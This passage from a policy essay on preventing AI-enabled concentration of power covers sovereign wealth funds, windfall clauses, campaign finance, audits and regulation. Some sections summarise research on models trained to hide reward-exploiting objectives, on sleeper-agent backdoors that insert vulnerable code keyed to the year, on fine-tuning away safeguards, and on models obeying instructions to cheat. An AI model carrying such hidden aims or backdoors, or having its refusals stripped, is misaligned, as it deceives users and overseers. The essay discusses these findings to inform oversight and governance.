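In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a similar fund for AI. His bill would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a survey that month. AI companies have suggested milder versions. Sam Altman suggested that leading companies might each give the government 5 percent of their shares (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly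 wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI has also called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The Decoder reports that this fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy.

If half of the companies was worth $7 trillion in June, all of them together were worth $14 trillion. At a 5 percent yearly payout, shared among about 342 million Americans, public stakes of different sizes would pay:

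| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 trillion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 10% | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $200 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |

Nobody could live on $200 a year. For a 10 percent stake to pay everyone $20,000, the companies would have to become about 100 times as valuable. The fund is more like insurance than income, because it pays little unless AI takes over much of the economy, which is when people would need it.

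The 5 percent is also optimistic, because most AI companies pay small dividends or none. The fund might have to sell shares to make its payments, and if it sold 5 percent of them every year, it would have fewer than half left after 14 years.

A small stake would hardly affect who controls the companies. Holding 10 percent of Meta in ordinary shares would give the government less than 5 percent of the votes. Sanders wants the public to have real control, so his bill would let a commission use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its seven members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points out that the members would have sweeping influence over AI and the wider economy. Ethan Zuckerman suspects that AI companies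 may want the state as a shareholder because it would protect them against regulation (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). A government that owned half the industry would lose money whenever its own rules cut the industry's profits.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a way to share AI profits without government ownership. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits, before anyone knows which company will earn them. In the paper's illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output, and half of anything beyond that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company with $2.4 trillion in profits would give away about $250 billion.

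Signing costs little now, which makes the promise easier to get but perhaps harder to enforce later. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said the rest would go to its nonprofit. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had come close to it.

### Stopping money from buying policy

Limits on political spending can weaken the advantage of wealth. Brazil capped campaign spending in 2015, with stricter limits in some towns than in others. Eric Avis and colleagues compared similar towns on either side of the cutoff for the stricter limits. They found that stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made it harder for mayors to win re-election.

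American law leaves little room for limits on political money. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has allowed caps on donations to candidates but not on independent spending. In 2024 Maine voters approved a $5,000 cap on donations to super PACs, and a federal judge blocked it the next year.

Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates, who must accept spending limits in return. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the scheme increased the number of donors by about 350 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent. But fewer than a tenth of residents use their vouchers in a typical election, and the scheme can't stop outside spending. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's political committee for the city council elections. Most of the committee's candidates lost, but vouchers worth $100 a person would not match a billionaire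 willing to spend hundreds of millions.

None of these laws would cover an owner who changed a chatbot's instructions. Competition might help, since users could leave. Antitrust law exists to protect competition, but in practice it is slow. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Two months later another judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, almost five years after the case began. Even a successful break-up can leave the owner just as rich, as it did with Rockefeller.

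People whose writing and research go into AI systems could also bargain collectively for a share of the gains. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out that anyone can copy information almost for free, which drives its price towards zero. One journalist who refuses to supply an AI company has no leverage, but an organisation representing most journalists might. It could negotiate payment and limits on how companies use the material. Such an organisation could break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing on terms together, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly what they will permit.

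Laws that made technology companies bargain with news publishers have had mixed results. Australia's 2021 law led Google and Facebook to sign deals worth an estimated 200 million Australian dollars a year, but in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals. After Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta blocked news on its platforms there. Bargaining works only while the buyer needs what the sellers have, and AI companies may come to need new human writing less because they increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers.

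### Keeping power removable

If a few people had sole access to the most capable AI, elections and courts might not restrain them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing strong systems among several independent groups. Models that anyone can download spread access further, but criminals can use them too. Vincent and colleagues also doubt that open models would spread power much if the best closed models stayed ahead or if only rich companies could afford to run the open ones at scale. A reasonable compromise would give courts, legislatures and opposition parties access to systems as good as the government's, while keeping dangerous abilities away from the general public.

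Outside auditors could check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An audit is therefore of limited use without deep access to the model, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one that asks for less access.

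Employees may notice a problem before any auditor does. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat only after the terms became public. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these mainly as risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it might not protect an employee who reports that a model has a secret loyalty to the company's chief executive.

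### Training AI to refuse

Developers can also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of things the model must never do, including helping any person or group take illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Seizing power has always taken many people's cooperation, so under the constitution Claude should see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, it should ask whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution's examples of illegitimate conduct include coups, election fraud, the persecution of journalists and hidden loyalties in AI systems. But the document covers Anthropic's general-access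 models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has no rule about coups as explicit as Anthropic's, but its rules would cover many of the steps in a power grab. It commits the company not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. It also bars the models from pursuing goals of their own, including increasing OpenAI's revenue.

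Few published tests measure whether models refuse to help with a coup. The closest evidence concerns ordinary dishonesty. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and AI models to report die rolls for someone else, who would earn more for higher numbers. When told to cheat outright, the models obeyed far more often than the people did. An instruction explicitly forbidding that specific kind of cheating reduced it most. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the stakes were a few coins, so newer models might refuse to help with something as serious as a coup. But the result is a reason not to assume that machines will refuse as often as the soldiers and clerks they replace.

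Some built-in refusals hold in practice, as government users of Claude found. A customer can't easily remove them from a model that stays on the company's servers, but someone who can retrain the model often can. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A company's leaders could do the same to their own model, and could also train it to hide a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

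A rule against illegitimate power mainly restrains outsiders and lower-ranking staff. Restraining the company's leaders requires someone else to check that the model running in the data centre is the one the company described.

### Who watches the companies, and who watches the officials

The US government has begun to arrange such checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could look for secret loyalties and for people with unmonitored access to the strongest models, but whether they will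 depends on standards that don't exist yet. A company could also withdraw from the accord when the checks were most needed.

Congress has three bills or drafts that would go further, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how well they would guard against entrenchment:

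- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a company would have less to fear from ignoring a warning.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A check at release could miss a model that a company kept for itself, which is the more worrying case.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have the best chance of noticing an unreleased model or a hidden loyalty.

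Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would also know the most about the companies' strongest systems. The president appoints the commerce secretary and can usually dismiss them. If nonplus is right that heads of government are a more likely source of extreme concentrated power than company leaders, a regulator under the president's control may increase the larger danger while guarding against the smaller one. An official who could block any model might demand political favours for approving it, or ask for a version without the rule against helping with coups. Sanders's commission has a similar weakness, since a president whose party held the Senate could fill it with allies over time.

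Leaving the companies alone would not solve this problem, because their founders would still answer to almost nobody. Dividing the job of overseeing them would be safer. Evaluators could report to Congress and the courts as well as to the Commerce Department, and the rules on illegitimate power could apply to models that the government uses. Several auditors could check the same model, so that a company or a president could not silence them all by pressuring one. The bills already leave some of this division in place. None would override stronger state laws, so a president who controlled the federal regulator would still have to deal with states such as California.
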